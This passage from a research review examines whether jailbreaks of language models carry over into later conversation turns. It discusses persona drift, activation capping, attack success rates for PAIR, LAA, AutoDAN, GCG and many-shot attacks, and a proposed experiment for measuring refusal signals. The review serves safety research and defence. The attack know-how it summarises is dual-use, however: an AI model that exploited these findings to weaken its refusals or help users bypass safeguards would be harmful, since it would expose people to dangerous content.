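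$$R^2_{\text{move}} = \frac{R^2\,(1-\rho)^2}{2\,(1-\rho R^2)}$$

With $R^2 = 0.65$, near the middle of the reported range, the formula gives 0.33 if consecutive messages are unrelated and 0.10 if $\rho = 0.55$. Consecutive messages on one topic could easily be that similar, so a model that resets completely could produce both reported figures.

A model that partly carries its position over from turn to turn could produce these results too. The simulated user wrote each message in answer to the model's last reply, so the message contains traces of the model's earlier position. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation so far. A cleaner test would be to send the same message after several conversation histories and compare the positions of the replies.

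### First-turn personas and second-turn harm

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the persona in one turn predicts harmful replies in the next. They combined the 275 role prompts with ten harmless questions to make 2,750 opening turns, then followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions as the second turn. The opening turn's position on the axis had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with the share of harmful second replies, explaining roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful replies.

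A persona's distance from the default assistant makes harmful replies possible more than it causes them. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the default, but the demon role produced harmful replies more often. Qin and colleagues found a similar difference between benign and malicious personas.

Although the harmful question had nothing to do with the opening question, this may not be a clean test of carry-over, because the role prompt was still in the context at the second turn and could have affected the second reply directly. Deleting the prompt while keeping the first reply would show whether the first turn's persona persists without the instruction that produced it.

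### Holding a model near the assistant

Lu and colleagues used the axis for an intervention they call activation capping. Where $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the axis and $\tau$ is a threshold, they apply

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

With $v$ scaled to length 1 and a threshold of 5, an activation with a projection of 3 moves up by 2, while one with a projection of 6 doesn't change. So the edit changes only activations that have left the assistant's usual range. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role-playing data, about the average for assistant replies. They applied the edit to eight layers in Qwen and sixteen in Llama.

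Capping cut harmful replies to the harmful-character prompts by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The true gain may be somewhat smaller, because the researchers chose the layers and threshold by comparing results on these same evaluations. They also replayed conversations in which Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions, and others in which Qwen or Llama had supported a distressed user's withdrawal from other people. With capping, the models hedged or directed the user towards other people. The cap was active at every token of every turn, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single correction would last.

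One conversation comes closer to showing a reset without any intervention. The first message told Qwen to play a broker of insider information, and its early replies gave unethical advice from a position far from the assistant. Questions about the character's background moved the position further away, and requests for ordinary explanations brought it back into the assistant range. Qwen had consistently complied with the earlier harmful requests, but it refused the next one, about a different crime, in half of the samples.

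The role instruction was still in the context, so the later ordinary turns must have reduced its influence. But Qwen still answered in the other half of the samples, even though its position was back in the normal range. Refusal seems to have recovered less completely than the persona, although this is one conversation, and Lu and colleagues do not report how often Qwen refuses the same request at the start of a conversation.

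### Assigned roles that fade and drift that lasts

Studies of assigned roles without jailbreaks report a similar fading. According to the review in *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and suggested that the system prompt loses influence as the text after it grows. Other studies in the review found that models eventually return to their default way of responding. If this applies to jailbreaks, a persona that appears only in the first message should weaken by itself, but a framing that every message repeats, as in the conversations that Li, Zhang and colleagues measured, would not be expected to fade for the same reason.

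Drift can also last through a long session. *ContextEcho* (2026) is a benchmark of long coding sessions in which the model works as an agent. It covers 23 models on one session and 57 sessions in all. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how far a model's answers to standard questions kept an assistant's manner. In a session of 1,242 turns, the score stayed below that of a control filled with neutral text of the same length, by 0.72 points on average. The gap often appeared early instead of growing steadily, and it remained after five rounds of compaction, in which software replaces the earlier conversation with a shorter version.

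These results seem to conflict with the stable coding conversations of Lu and colleagues, but those lasted at most 15 turns and the measures differ. Average gaps ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 across models, so some did not drift at all. Drift that survives compaction must come from the text that remains, such as the summary. The score measures only manner, so it can't show whether these models also refused less.

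### Personality prompts and fixed attacks

In an ordinary product, the persona often comes from a system prompt that stays in place for the whole conversation. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested how such a prompt changes a model's resistance to jailbreaks. An "operational state" is the condition that earlier context puts a model in. They tested seven open models without a persona prompt and with each of five persona prompts. Each prompt described a person high in one of the Big Five personality traits, such as conscientiousness or agreeableness, and none mentioned safety.

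The attacks were PAIR, LAA and AutoDAN. LAA refines its text using the probabilities of the model's output words, and AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts over many generations. The researchers produced each attack text once, without a personality prompt, and reused it in every state with 50 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates for some of the combinations.

| Model and attack | No personality prompt | Lowest of the five | Highest of the five |
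|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, LAA | 2% | 10% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B, LAA | 14% | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LAA | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AutoDAN | 54% | 2% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LAA | 92% | 90% | 96% |

The conscientious persona raised LAA's success rate against Llama 2 7B from 2% to 58%, and the agreeable one lowered AutoDAN's against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. No trait was consistently safe or unsafe. In Llama 2 13B, the five traits stayed in the same order of average success across ten paraphrases of each description, so the meaning of the description matters and not just its wording. Everyday role prompts that users had shared online had similar effects. Llama 2 7B answered 86% of the attacked requests when prompted to act as a creative writing coach and 10% when prompted to act as an executive assistant.

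The rise from 2% to 58% depends heavily on the test set. A similar rise, from 1.5% to 53.9%, appeared on the full 520 AdvBench requests, but on two other collections LAA failed against Llama 2 7B in every state. The rise also depends on using the model's most probable output. With more random sampling, LAA succeeded 20% of the time without a personality prompt, and the differences between states narrowed.

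Park and colleagues then looked for a matching change in the activations. They trained a probe on Llama 2 13B to predict, from the last token before the reply, whether LAA would succeed. Its AUROC was at least 0.97, and the average projection for each personality had a correlation of 0.94 with that personality's attack success rate. Much of that correlation is expected, because a probe trained to separate successes from failures will tend to give higher scores to personalities with more successes. A fairer test was to apply the probe to the role prompts that users had shared, which it had not seen in training. There, the AUROC was 0.89 and the correlation was 0.61.

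The researchers call this a refusal-related axis, though they fitted it to jailbreak outcomes rather than to the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests. They did not edit activations along it, and they describe it as predictive, not causal. Still, text placed well before an unchanged attack was associated with a different value on this axis at the start of the reply. Carry-over from earlier turns would require an effect of this kind.

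### Plain harmful requests under a standing persona

The personality prompts changed how well a jailbreak worked, but when Park and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any attack, the success rate was 0% in every state.

Suppose a model with such a persona answers a jailbroken request and then receives an unrelated harmful request with no attack text of its own. If only the persona lasts, the model should refuse. If it answers, the cause is more likely something else in the context, such as the earlier attack text or the model's own harmful reply.

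The prediction applies only to ordinary personas. In tests by Lu and colleagues, harmful characters alone produced harmful replies to most questions, so such a character could affect every request for as long as its description keeps influencing the model. A lasting persona can therefore explain carry-over when the persona is itself the jailbreak, but much less easily when the jailbreak was a suffix or a rewritten request.

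The zero success rate is also limited evidence about the refusal signal. With 50 requests per model and state, a true rate of up to about 6% could plausibly give no successes. The judge counted only replies with the maximum score of 10, so partial answers did not count as successes. Park and colleagues also report no activations for the plain requests, and a persona could have weakened the refusal signal considerably without producing an answer. They set the states only with system prompts and leave accumulated conversation history to future work, so the model had not already given a harmful answer in any of their tests.

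## An unrelated harmful request after a successful jailbreak

Neither Li, Zhang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues tested the simplest case of carry-over, in which a user jailbreaks a model to get one answer and then makes an unrelated harmful request in plain words. Li, Zhang and colleagues recorded refusal projections turn by turn, but only in conversations with a single harmful goal. In the tests by Park and colleagues, the models that refused every plain harmful request had not yet answered a harmful one.

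Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, measured how often models comply with an unrelated harmful request after a successful jailbreak. This is a different group from the one that wrote *Beyond a Single Direction*. They finished a first draft in June 2024, so the fifteen models they tested, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Claude 3 Sonnet, are now old.

### Unrelated and related second questions

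The first turn was one of the 320 test questions in HarmBench, put to the model through one of four attacks: PAIR, AutoDAN, GCG (an optimised suffix) or TAP (a branching version of PAIR). For Claude 3 Sonnet, the researchers reused the prompts they had made against Llama 3 8B instead of attacking Sonnet directly.

They then tested two kinds of second turn. For the unrelated test, they asked ten other HarmBench questions after every first turn, each in its own copy of the conversation and without attack text, for a total of 3,200 second questions per model and attack. For the related test, they asked up to eleven general follow-up questions, such as a request for more detail, but only when the first turn had produced a harmful answer.

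Averaged over all the models, 20% to 29% of the unrelated questions succeeded, depending on the first-turn attack, and 53% to 65% of the related ones. Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet were well below both averages:

| Model and first-turn attack | First turns answered | Unrelated second questions answered | Related second questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 16.3% | 10.5% | 25.3% |
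| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 11.3% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, TAP | 24.1% | 11.2% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN | 23.4% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, GCG | 5.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, PAIR | 6.9% | 10.9% | 17.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TAP | 13.4% | 11.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, AutoDAN | 0.3% | 2.6% | 10.0% |

The difference between the two rates does not isolate the effect of staying on topic, because the unrelated rate covers all first turns, including failed attacks, while the related rate covers only successful ones. When GCG prompts were the first turn for Claude, about 94% of the conversations used to calculate the unrelated rate began with a failed attack.

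The two rates also come from different judges. HarmBench's classifier marked the unrelated answers, while Claude 3 Sonnet scored the related ones from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counted as harmful. On 100 answers, Claude's verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement). Copyright requests, which make up a quarter of the test set, widen the gap. Claude was instructed to count any answer about copyrighted text as a violation, accurate or not, but HarmBench's classifier is much stricter about what counts. In *HarmBench* (2024), the models answered an average of 23.8% of standard harmful requests when asked directly, but only 7.5% of copyright requests.

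### Splitting the unrelated rate by the outcome of the first turn

A fairer comparison would use only the unrelated questions that followed a successful first turn. Yang and colleagues do not report that rate, but they give the share of first turns that succeeded and, in a separate table, a rate for cases where the first turn failed and the second succeeded. Let $s$ be the share of successful first turns, $u$ the unrelated rate over all first turns, $b$ the rate after failed ones and $a$ the rate after successful ones. Then

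$$u = s\,a + (1-s)\,b \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{u-(1-s)\,b}{s}$$

For Llama 3 8B and GCG, this gives $(10.47 - 0.8375 \times 7.13)/0.1625 \approx 27.7\%$. The other rows follow in the same way:

| Model and first-turn attack | Successful first turns, of 320 | Unrelated questions answered after a failed first turn | After a successful first turn (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 52 | 7.1% | 28% |
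| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 36 | 6.7% | 35% |
| Llama 3 8B, TAP | 77 | 5.7% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B, AutoDAN | 75 | 2.6% | 27% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, GCG | 18 | 7.5% | 74% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, PAIR | 22 | 7.8% | 52% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TAP | 43 | 6.6% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, AutoDAN | 1 | 2.6% | 0% |

At face value, the difference between unrelated and related questions disappears for Llama 3 and reverses for Claude, and a successful jailbreak makes the next request several times more likely to succeed.

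The calculation assumes that the paper's rate for failed first turns is a share of the questions asked after failed first turns, but it could be a share of all 3,200 questions. The first reading is more likely because the rate in the last row (2.57%) is higher than the overall unrelated rate (2.56%), which would be impossible under the second reading. The 0.01-point difference might be rounding, though. The second reading would lower the calculated figures to 21–29% for Llama 3 and 35–67% for Claude, excluding the AutoDAN row. Claude's figures are fragile under either reading. With GCG, an error of one percentage point in the rate after failed first turns moves the calculated rate, which is based on only 18 first-turn answers, by about 17 points.

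The results for Zephyr 7B, a model that answers most harmful requests, have a more serious problem. With AutoDAN, the same calculation gives 93% after a successful first turn and 7.6% after a failed one. If the second questions were a random draw from the test set, about a quarter of them would be copyright requests, and no attack in HarmBench got Zephyr to answer more than 15% of those. Even if Zephyr answered all the remaining questions, it could reach only about 79%, which is below both the 93% and the 85% that the alternative reading of the table gives.

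Zephyr's failures suggest why. Under AutoDAN, 24.7% of its first turns failed, almost exactly the share of copyright requests in the set, and the second questions linked to those failures succeeded about as rarely as copyright requests do. The second questions may have tended to be of the same type as the first, or the table may sort them by whether the attack on that same question had failed as a first turn, regardless of the conversation they appeared in. Either way, the split may mostly separate questions that are hard to answer from questions that are easy, and Llama 3's results could contain the same error. The published denominators make the calculation possible, but they don't show that a successful first turn caused the higher rate.

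### Comparison with a fresh conversation

Yang and colleagues did not report how often the models answer the same questions in a new conversation with no attack. HarmBench reports this baseline for all of the fifteen models except Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Sonnet. Yang and colleagues used the same 320 questions and HarmBench's classifier. The table compares how often models answered HarmBench's direct requests with how often they answered the unrelated second questions. The last row is an average calculated from the two papers' figures.

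| Model | Fresh conversation, no attack | After GCG | After PAIR | After TAP | After AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.1% | 3.2% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 7B | 13.1% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 29.3% |
| Vicuna 13B | 20.0% | 13.8% | 15.3% | 17.7% | 39.8% |
| Zephyr 7B | 67.8% | 66.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| Mean of the 13 shared models | 24.4% | 22.7% | 21.9% | 22.7% | 32.2% |

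After GCG, PAIR and TAP, the models answered unrelated questions about as often as they would have without a jailbreak, so much of the overall rate of 20% to 29% is ordinary compliance by weakly trained models. That rate is not evidence of carry-over, but carry-over could still exist, because a rise after successful first turns and a fall after refusals could cancel out.

AutoDAN is the exception, which may be due to the type of attack. Its prompts start from hand-written jailbreaks, which often set up a framing that could apply to any later question, while a GCG suffix or a PAIR rewrite is made for one request. If the framing is responsible, the rate is higher after AutoDAN because the original jailbreak is still in the context and continues to work, as a role-play would.

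The best sign of carry-over from the other attacks is in Llama 2 7B, whose rate rose from 0.6% to between 2.4% and 3.8%. This comparison doesn't depend on the doubtful split. But 0.6% is only two questions out of 320, and the two groups of researchers may have run the model with different settings. The larger Llama 2 13B showed no such rise.

Yang and colleagues also count the questions that a model answered as a second turn but not when attacked in the first. This gain, which they call a free lunch for the attacker, averaged 9% to 12%, with 9% to 15% for Llama 3 8B and 9% to 12% for Claude. But each question came up about ten times as a second turn, so the model had about ten chances to answer it. In the two models that the researchers tested further, the gain almost doubled when they raised the number of second questions per conversation from 10 to 200. Asking each question ten times in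 fresh conversations would have shown how much of the gain comes from repetition.

Yang and colleagues continued for up to five turns after a GCG attack on the two smaller Llama 2 models. Success rates were 3.8% and 3.2% at the second turn, then 78% and 80% at the third, and they stayed between 67% and 80% through the fifth. They describe this as what happens once a model has answered the second question, so the later rates probably cover only the few conversations in which it did. If so, a model that has given two harmful answers, the second without an attack, very often gives a third, which would be the paper's strongest behavioural evidence of carry-over. However, the paper doesn't define the denominators, and it calls these questions unrelated but names the set of related ones.

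### Fifty replies under the same pressure

A longer conversation gives a model more chances to start refusing again. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed conversations for up to 51 replies. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal without using jailbreak text, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

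The researchers count the opening message as depth 0 and each later message as one step, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, the model and the simulated user each wrote two versions of every message. The researchers followed every branch and repeated this with ten random seeds. For depth 101, they followed 2,500 separate conversations for each model and goal. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

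| Model | Subject of the request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Specialist medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Specialist medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Specialist medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

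The paper illustrates only one run, with Llama and the medical request. In that run, safety fell to about 45% by depth 11. Most of the decline happened early, beginning around depth 3 or 4, and the rest was slower.

After depth 30 to 40, the simulated user's messages grew milder and the classifier rated around half or more of them as safe, yet the share of the model's replies rated safe kept falling. If refusal depended only on the latest message, that share should have recovered. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions remain in the context and make further ones more likely.

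Conversation length, the user's accumulated messages and the model's own replies all grow together, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The researchers also point out that a message rated safe may still pursue the harmful goal through indirect wording or by referring back to earlier turns. A mild request to continue, for instance, depends on the previous reply for its meaning. The experiment had no comparison conversation with a harmless goal, and the researchers acknowledge that the classifier's labels might shift as the text around each reply becomes more adversarial.

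The goal never changed, so this study is closer to the related questions in Yang's benchmark than to the unrelated ones. It shows that a model can keep complying with one harmful project for dozens of replies. No one has yet tested whether the model would have refused a plain request about something else at depth 50.

### The nearest activation measurements

Both studies measured only behaviour. Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no study that measured the refusal or harmfulness signal on an unrelated harmful request after a successful jailbreak, though one could have been published elsewhere.

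The closest result concerns many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills the context with harmful questions and answers before the real request. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put between 1 and 16 question-answer pairs of this kind before the same harmful request. They plotted the final token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on two dimensions fitted beforehand to separate harmful and harmless prompts. With one pair, the activation lay among those of the harmful prompts. It moved steadily towards the harmless side as they added pairs, and with 16 it was entirely on that side.

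The wording of the request never changed, so softer language cannot explain the movement, though it could in the projections by Li, Zhang and colleagues. Earlier harmful exchanges, or at least a lot of earlier text, changed how the model processed the same words. The experiment has no control with 16 harmless pairs, so ordinary drift could account for part of the movement. The two plotted dimensions also don't separate harmfulness from refusal. Finally, the attacker supplied the harmful answers, whereas after a real jailbreak the model has written its own.

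Chen and colleagues explain the drift as a temporary version of harmful fine-tuning. In their derivation, $N$ harmful examples shift the activation $Z$ of the request by approximately

$$\Delta Z \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ sets the step size. As written, this is an average over the examples, so sixteen similar ones would produce the same shift as one. To get a drift that grows with $N$, the step size would have to grow too. The measured drift therefore doesn't show that their explanation is right.

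Their defence inserts one example of a harmful question and a refusal, and its effect depends heavily on where the example is placed. With 32 harmful pairs in the context, many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 63.5% of the time on HarmBench. The success rate fell to 58.0% with the example at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it after the request. Similarly, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that refusals late in a conversation reduced compliance more than early ones. But an example placed after the request can affect only the tokens that follow, so the model may be refusing because it is continuing the pattern it has just processed.

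*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports that, in models that process images as well as text, attack success increased with the number of harmful examples in the context and with their share of all the examples. Harmless examples counteracted the harmful ones. If a model's own answers have the same effect as these examples, a few ordinary turns after a jailbreak should weaken any carry-over to an unrelated harmful request.

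### Histories for a direct test

A test of carry-over needs the same new request after several different histories. The request should be harmful, unrelated to the earlier question and free of attack text, and the model should refuse it reliably in a fresh conversation. The histories can then vary one element at a time:

| History before the new request | Attack text | Earlier reply | What it controls for |
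|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | Gives the full-strength signal |
| Harmless question | No | Harmless answer | Having any earlier turn |
| Harmless question inside the attack text | Yes | Harmless answer | The attack text alone |
| Harmful question | No | Harmful answer | The harmful exchange alone |
| Harmful question inside the attack text | Yes | Refusal | A failed attack |
| Harmful question inside the attack text | Yes | Harmful answer | The jailbroken history itself |

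The histories should have the same number of turns and about the same length. Researchers can collect a harmful answer once and place it in the context with or without the attack, instead of waiting for each history to occur naturally. Every first question then appears in every condition, which removes the problem that makes Yang's figures hard to split. The answers should come from the model under test, since text from another source might affect it differently.

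The first two rows are separate because an earlier harmless turn can itself change behaviour. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested nine production models on a question they often declined, which asked for a negative opinion about a class of institutions. Compliance fell in all nine, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points, when they first answered one factual question on the same topic. If a jailbroken history seems to have no effect compared with a fresh conversation, two opposite effects might therefore be cancelling out. Those questions asked for opinions, so the effect may differ in size for dangerous requests.

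The new request also has to be harmful in any context. Kwon took 24 requests that could be innocent or harmful, such as how to unlock a phone, and gave each a harmless or a harmful explanation. The small Qwen model refused 33% of the requests with the harmless explanation and 71% with the harmful one. A jailbroken history could similarly make an ambiguous request look more suspicious, and the refusal signal would then rise for reasons unrelated to how well the safety training still works.

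### Reading both signals on the new request

In the new turn, each run needs a harmfulness reading at the request-end position and a refusal reading at the reply-start position. The history comes before both positions, so it can affect both readings, whereas the closing instructions in the role-play prompts of Chowdhury and colleagues come after the request and can affect only the refusal reading.

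Researchers should compute the harmfulness and refusal directions from separate single requests, and fix both directions and a middle layer before looking at any conversation. The requests should include the mismatched cases that Zhao and colleagues used to tell the two signals apart. Researchers who fit a direction to the conversations themselves, as Husieva and Alvarez did, would be answering a different question.

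The readings need a common scale. No published study has defined one for this purpose, so the following measure is a proposal made here. Let $R_{\text{benign}}$ be the average refusal projection for the new harmful request after a harmless history, $R_{\text{jail}}$ the average for the same request after the jailbroken history, and $R_{\text{harmless}}$ the average for a harmless request after the harmless history. Then

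$$\text{carry-over} = \frac{R_{\text{benign}} - R_{\text{jail}}}{R_{\text{benign}} - R_{\text{harmless}}}$$

The numerator is the refusal signal lost because of the jailbreak. The denominator is the normal gap in that signal between a harmful request and a harmless one at the same depth in a conversation. A value of 0 means that the jailbreak did not change the signal, and 1 means that the harmful request now gives the same reading as a harmless one. The value is negative if the jailbroken history strengthens the signal. This could happen, since Chua and colleagues found high harmfulness readings in the replies to some jailbreaks, and those replies stay in the context.

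All the numbers in this example are invented:

| New request | History | Refusal projection (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmless | 6.0 |
| Harmful | Jailbroken | 4.5 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 1.0 |
| Harmless | Jailbroken | 0.0 |

The carry-over is $(6.0-4.5)/(6.0-1.0) = 0.30$, so the jailbreak has removed 30% of the normal gap. The raw drop of 1.5 isn't enough to measure the loss, because the normal gap can differ between models. If the first three projections in another model were 2.5, 1.0 and 1.0, the signal would also drop by 1.5, but the carry-over would be $1.5/1.5 = 1.0$, a complete loss.

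The formula doesn't use the fourth row, which shows that the jailbroken history also lowered the reading for the harmless request by 1.0. The gap between harmful and harmless requests is $4.5 - 0.0 = 4.5$ after that history, compared with 5.0 after the harmless one, so it shrank by only 10%. The other 20 points of the 30% loss come from a shift that affects every request. This shift may still matter, because refusal might depend on the absolute level of the signal. But it would need a different explanation, since the model would separate the two kinds of request almost as well as before.

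The same formula works for the harmfulness signal at the end of the request. With hypothetical projections of 8.0, 7.6 and 3.0, the carry-over is $0.4/5.0 = 0.08$. Together with a refusal carry-over of 0.30, this would describe a model that still represents the new request as harmful but has a weaker refusal signal.

The signal has reset only if it matches its reading in a fresh conversation, so carry-over can be zero without a reset. If the fresh reading were 7.0 in the invented example, a jailbroken history that gave 6.0 would have no carry-over by this measure, but the signal would still be 1.0 below the fresh reading. The harmless turns alone would have caused that drop.

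The ratio is unstable when its denominator is small, so it makes sense only where harmful and harmless requests are clearly separated. Researchers should average the projections before dividing, since a few requests with tiny gaps could otherwise dominate the result. They also need many different first questions and new requests. In the door-in-the-face study, most of the variation in the effect came from differences between items, so repeating the same item added little precision.

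### Relating the readings to the reply

The replies also need a judge, because a lower projection may not produce a harmful answer. An ordinary harmful-content classifier is a poor choice after a jailbreak. As *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out about many-shot attacks, a model may echo harmful text already in its context without answering the new request. The paper used StrongREJECT, whose score includes how specifically a reply answers the request. Judging only the new request and its reply would also keep the first harmful answer from influencing the verdict.

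The possible results would then point to different mechanisms:

| Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal at the start of the reply | Reply to the new request | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Refusal | No carry-over |
| Unchanged | Lower | Harmful answer | The history weakens refusal, as a suffix does |
| Lower | Lower | Harmful answer | The history changes how the request registers |
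| Unchanged | Unchanged | Harmful answer | Something outside the measured direction overrides refusal |
| Unchanged | Lower | Refusal | Partial loss that behaviour alone would miss |

The last row matters for interpreting Yang's results because a model that refuses 97% of unrelated requests after a jailbreak, as some of the Llama 2 models did, may have a refusal signal at full strength or one only just strong enough to cause refusal.

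If losing the signal caused the harmful answer, adding the missing amount (1.5 in the invented example) back at the template tokens should restore the refusal. This test needs a control that adds a random direction of the same size, because Kwon found that random edits can also bring back some refusals.

Finally, the researchers can place one, two, four or eight harmless turns between the jailbreak and the new request. The matching harmless history should include the same added turns. If carry-over shrinks with more turns, the signal recovers during ordinary conversation. If carry-over stays level, they can remove the attack text and the harmful answer one at a time to find out which is keeping the signal low.

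## Whether refusal carries over as compliance does

A refusal stays in the conversation just as a harmful answer does, so it could also affect how the model treats later requests. According to an argument that predates most of the activation research, a model slips easily from a well-behaved character into its opposite but seldom slips back. If that is right, one successful jailbreak should affect later turns much more than one refusal does.

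### The argument from evidence about character

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023) starts from the idea that a language model imitates the many writers and characters in its training text. The model's next words are a weighted mixture of what each possible character would write, and characters that better fit the text so far get more weight. After a chatbot has behaved politely for a while, the text still fits both a sincerely polite character and one that is only pretending. Nardo calls these the luigi and the waluigi, after a video-game hero and his villainous counterpart.

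The post makes three claims, which *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) separates. The first is the Waluigi effect itself, that training a model to have a property makes the opposite property easier to elicit, for instance because rules tend to appear in text alongside people who break them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) formally models a mechanism for this. The second claim, which *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* calls the collapse conjecture, is the asymmetric one. It holds that the waluigi is an attractor, a state the model falls into and then stays in. The third is that training on human ratings, the usual way of making a chatbot well-behaved, will fail to remove deceptive waluigis.

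The reasoning is about evidence. After a reply $x$, the odds between the two characters change by how much more likely one of them was to write it:

$$\frac{P(\text{pretender}\mid x)}{P(\text{sincere}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{pretender})}{P(\text{sincere})}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{pretender})}{P(x\mid \text{sincere})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pretender refuses half of all harmful requests, the sincere character refuses 99.9%, and the two start with even odds. A refusal is about twice as likely from the sincere character, so one refusal moves the odds to about 2 to 1 in its favour. A harmful answer is 500 times as likely from the pretender, so one harmful answer moves even odds to 500 to 1 in the pretender's favour, and it would then take nine refusals in a row to bring them back to about even. If the sincere character never answers harmful requests, no number of refusals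 after a harmful answer is enough.

Nardo also observed that in a collection of conversations with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, the chatbot turned rude or hostile and never turned friendly again. But the collection was meant to show the chatbot behaving badly, so it was unlikely to include conversations in which the chatbot recovered.

### How much of the argument survives

Nardo first argued that a long enough conversation would always end with the waluigi, because every word carries some chance of the switch. Commenters on the post showed that this doesn't follow. If the luigi always writes "A", while the waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, each "A" doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. When the odds start even, half of all conversations never contain a "B". Another commenter replied that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If it can use only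 the last ten letters, the waluigi's probability never drops below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" will eventually appear. Nardo conceded that the switch is not inevitable and that "attractor" may be the wrong word, but still held that the process is lopsided, because the waluigi's probability can jump to near certainty in a single word and stay there, while the luigi's grows slowly and can fall again.

The argument is also weaker for jailbreaks. A harmful answer is stronger evidence of a bad character the less likely the sincere character was to give it in that context. If an attack raises the sincere character's chance of answering from 0.1% to 25%, the pretender is only twice as likely to have given the answer, and one later refusal cancels that evidence. Complying after a suffix that works on almost any safety-trained model is therefore weak evidence of a bad character, while a harmful answer to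 a plain request is strong evidence. The lopsided effect should be largest when the model complied under the least pressure.

Nardo's argument concerns text. Applying it to activations requires assuming that the refusal signal on a harmful request reflects how much weight the model gives the well-behaved character. If so, a harmful answer should lower the signal on every later harmful request, including unrelated ones, because the character has changed. Harmless turns in between should restore little of it, since the well-behaved and rule-breaking characters answer harmless questions in the same way. A refusal should raise the refusal signal only slightly. The harmfulness signal should stay intact, because a character who breaks rules on purpose still recognises them.

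### A statement, a question and a "Yes"

No published experiment has tested these predictions after a jailbreak. The closest measurement of a refusal signal that falls and partly returns comes from *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026), which compared versions of a prompt rather than conversation turns. It tested Qwen3.5-VL-27B on a harmful claim written as a statement, as a question, and as a question followed by "Yes." The question withholds the speaker's endorsement, and the "Yes" restores it. Across 108 matched sets, the model refused 29.6% of the statements, 8.3% of the questions and 19.4% of the affirmed questions.

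Xu and colleagues computed a refusal direction from a separate set of prompts, as the difference in means between prompts the model refused and prompts it didn't. They measured the projection onto this direction at the last two tokens of the prompt, at layer 52 of 64. Turning the statement into a question lowered the projection in 99 of 105 further samples, and adding "Yes." restored 63% of the drop. Refusals recovered a little less, regaining 11.1 of the 21.3 points lost.

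The researchers then tried to restore refusal in 13 cases where the model refused the statement but not the other two versions. Each test added something to the activations of one of those two versions.

| Prompt | Added to its activations | Refusal restored |
|---|---|---|
| Question and "Yes." | Whole difference from the statement | 12 of 13 |
| Question and "Yes." | The part of that difference along the statement-to-question change | 11 of 13 |
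| Question and "Yes." | The same part, without its component along the refusal direction | 1 of 13 |
| Question alone | The same part, complete | 0 of 13 |
| Question alone | The same part, plus the missing amount along the refusal direction | 11 of 13 |
| Question alone | The same part, plus a random displacement of equal size | 1 of 13 |

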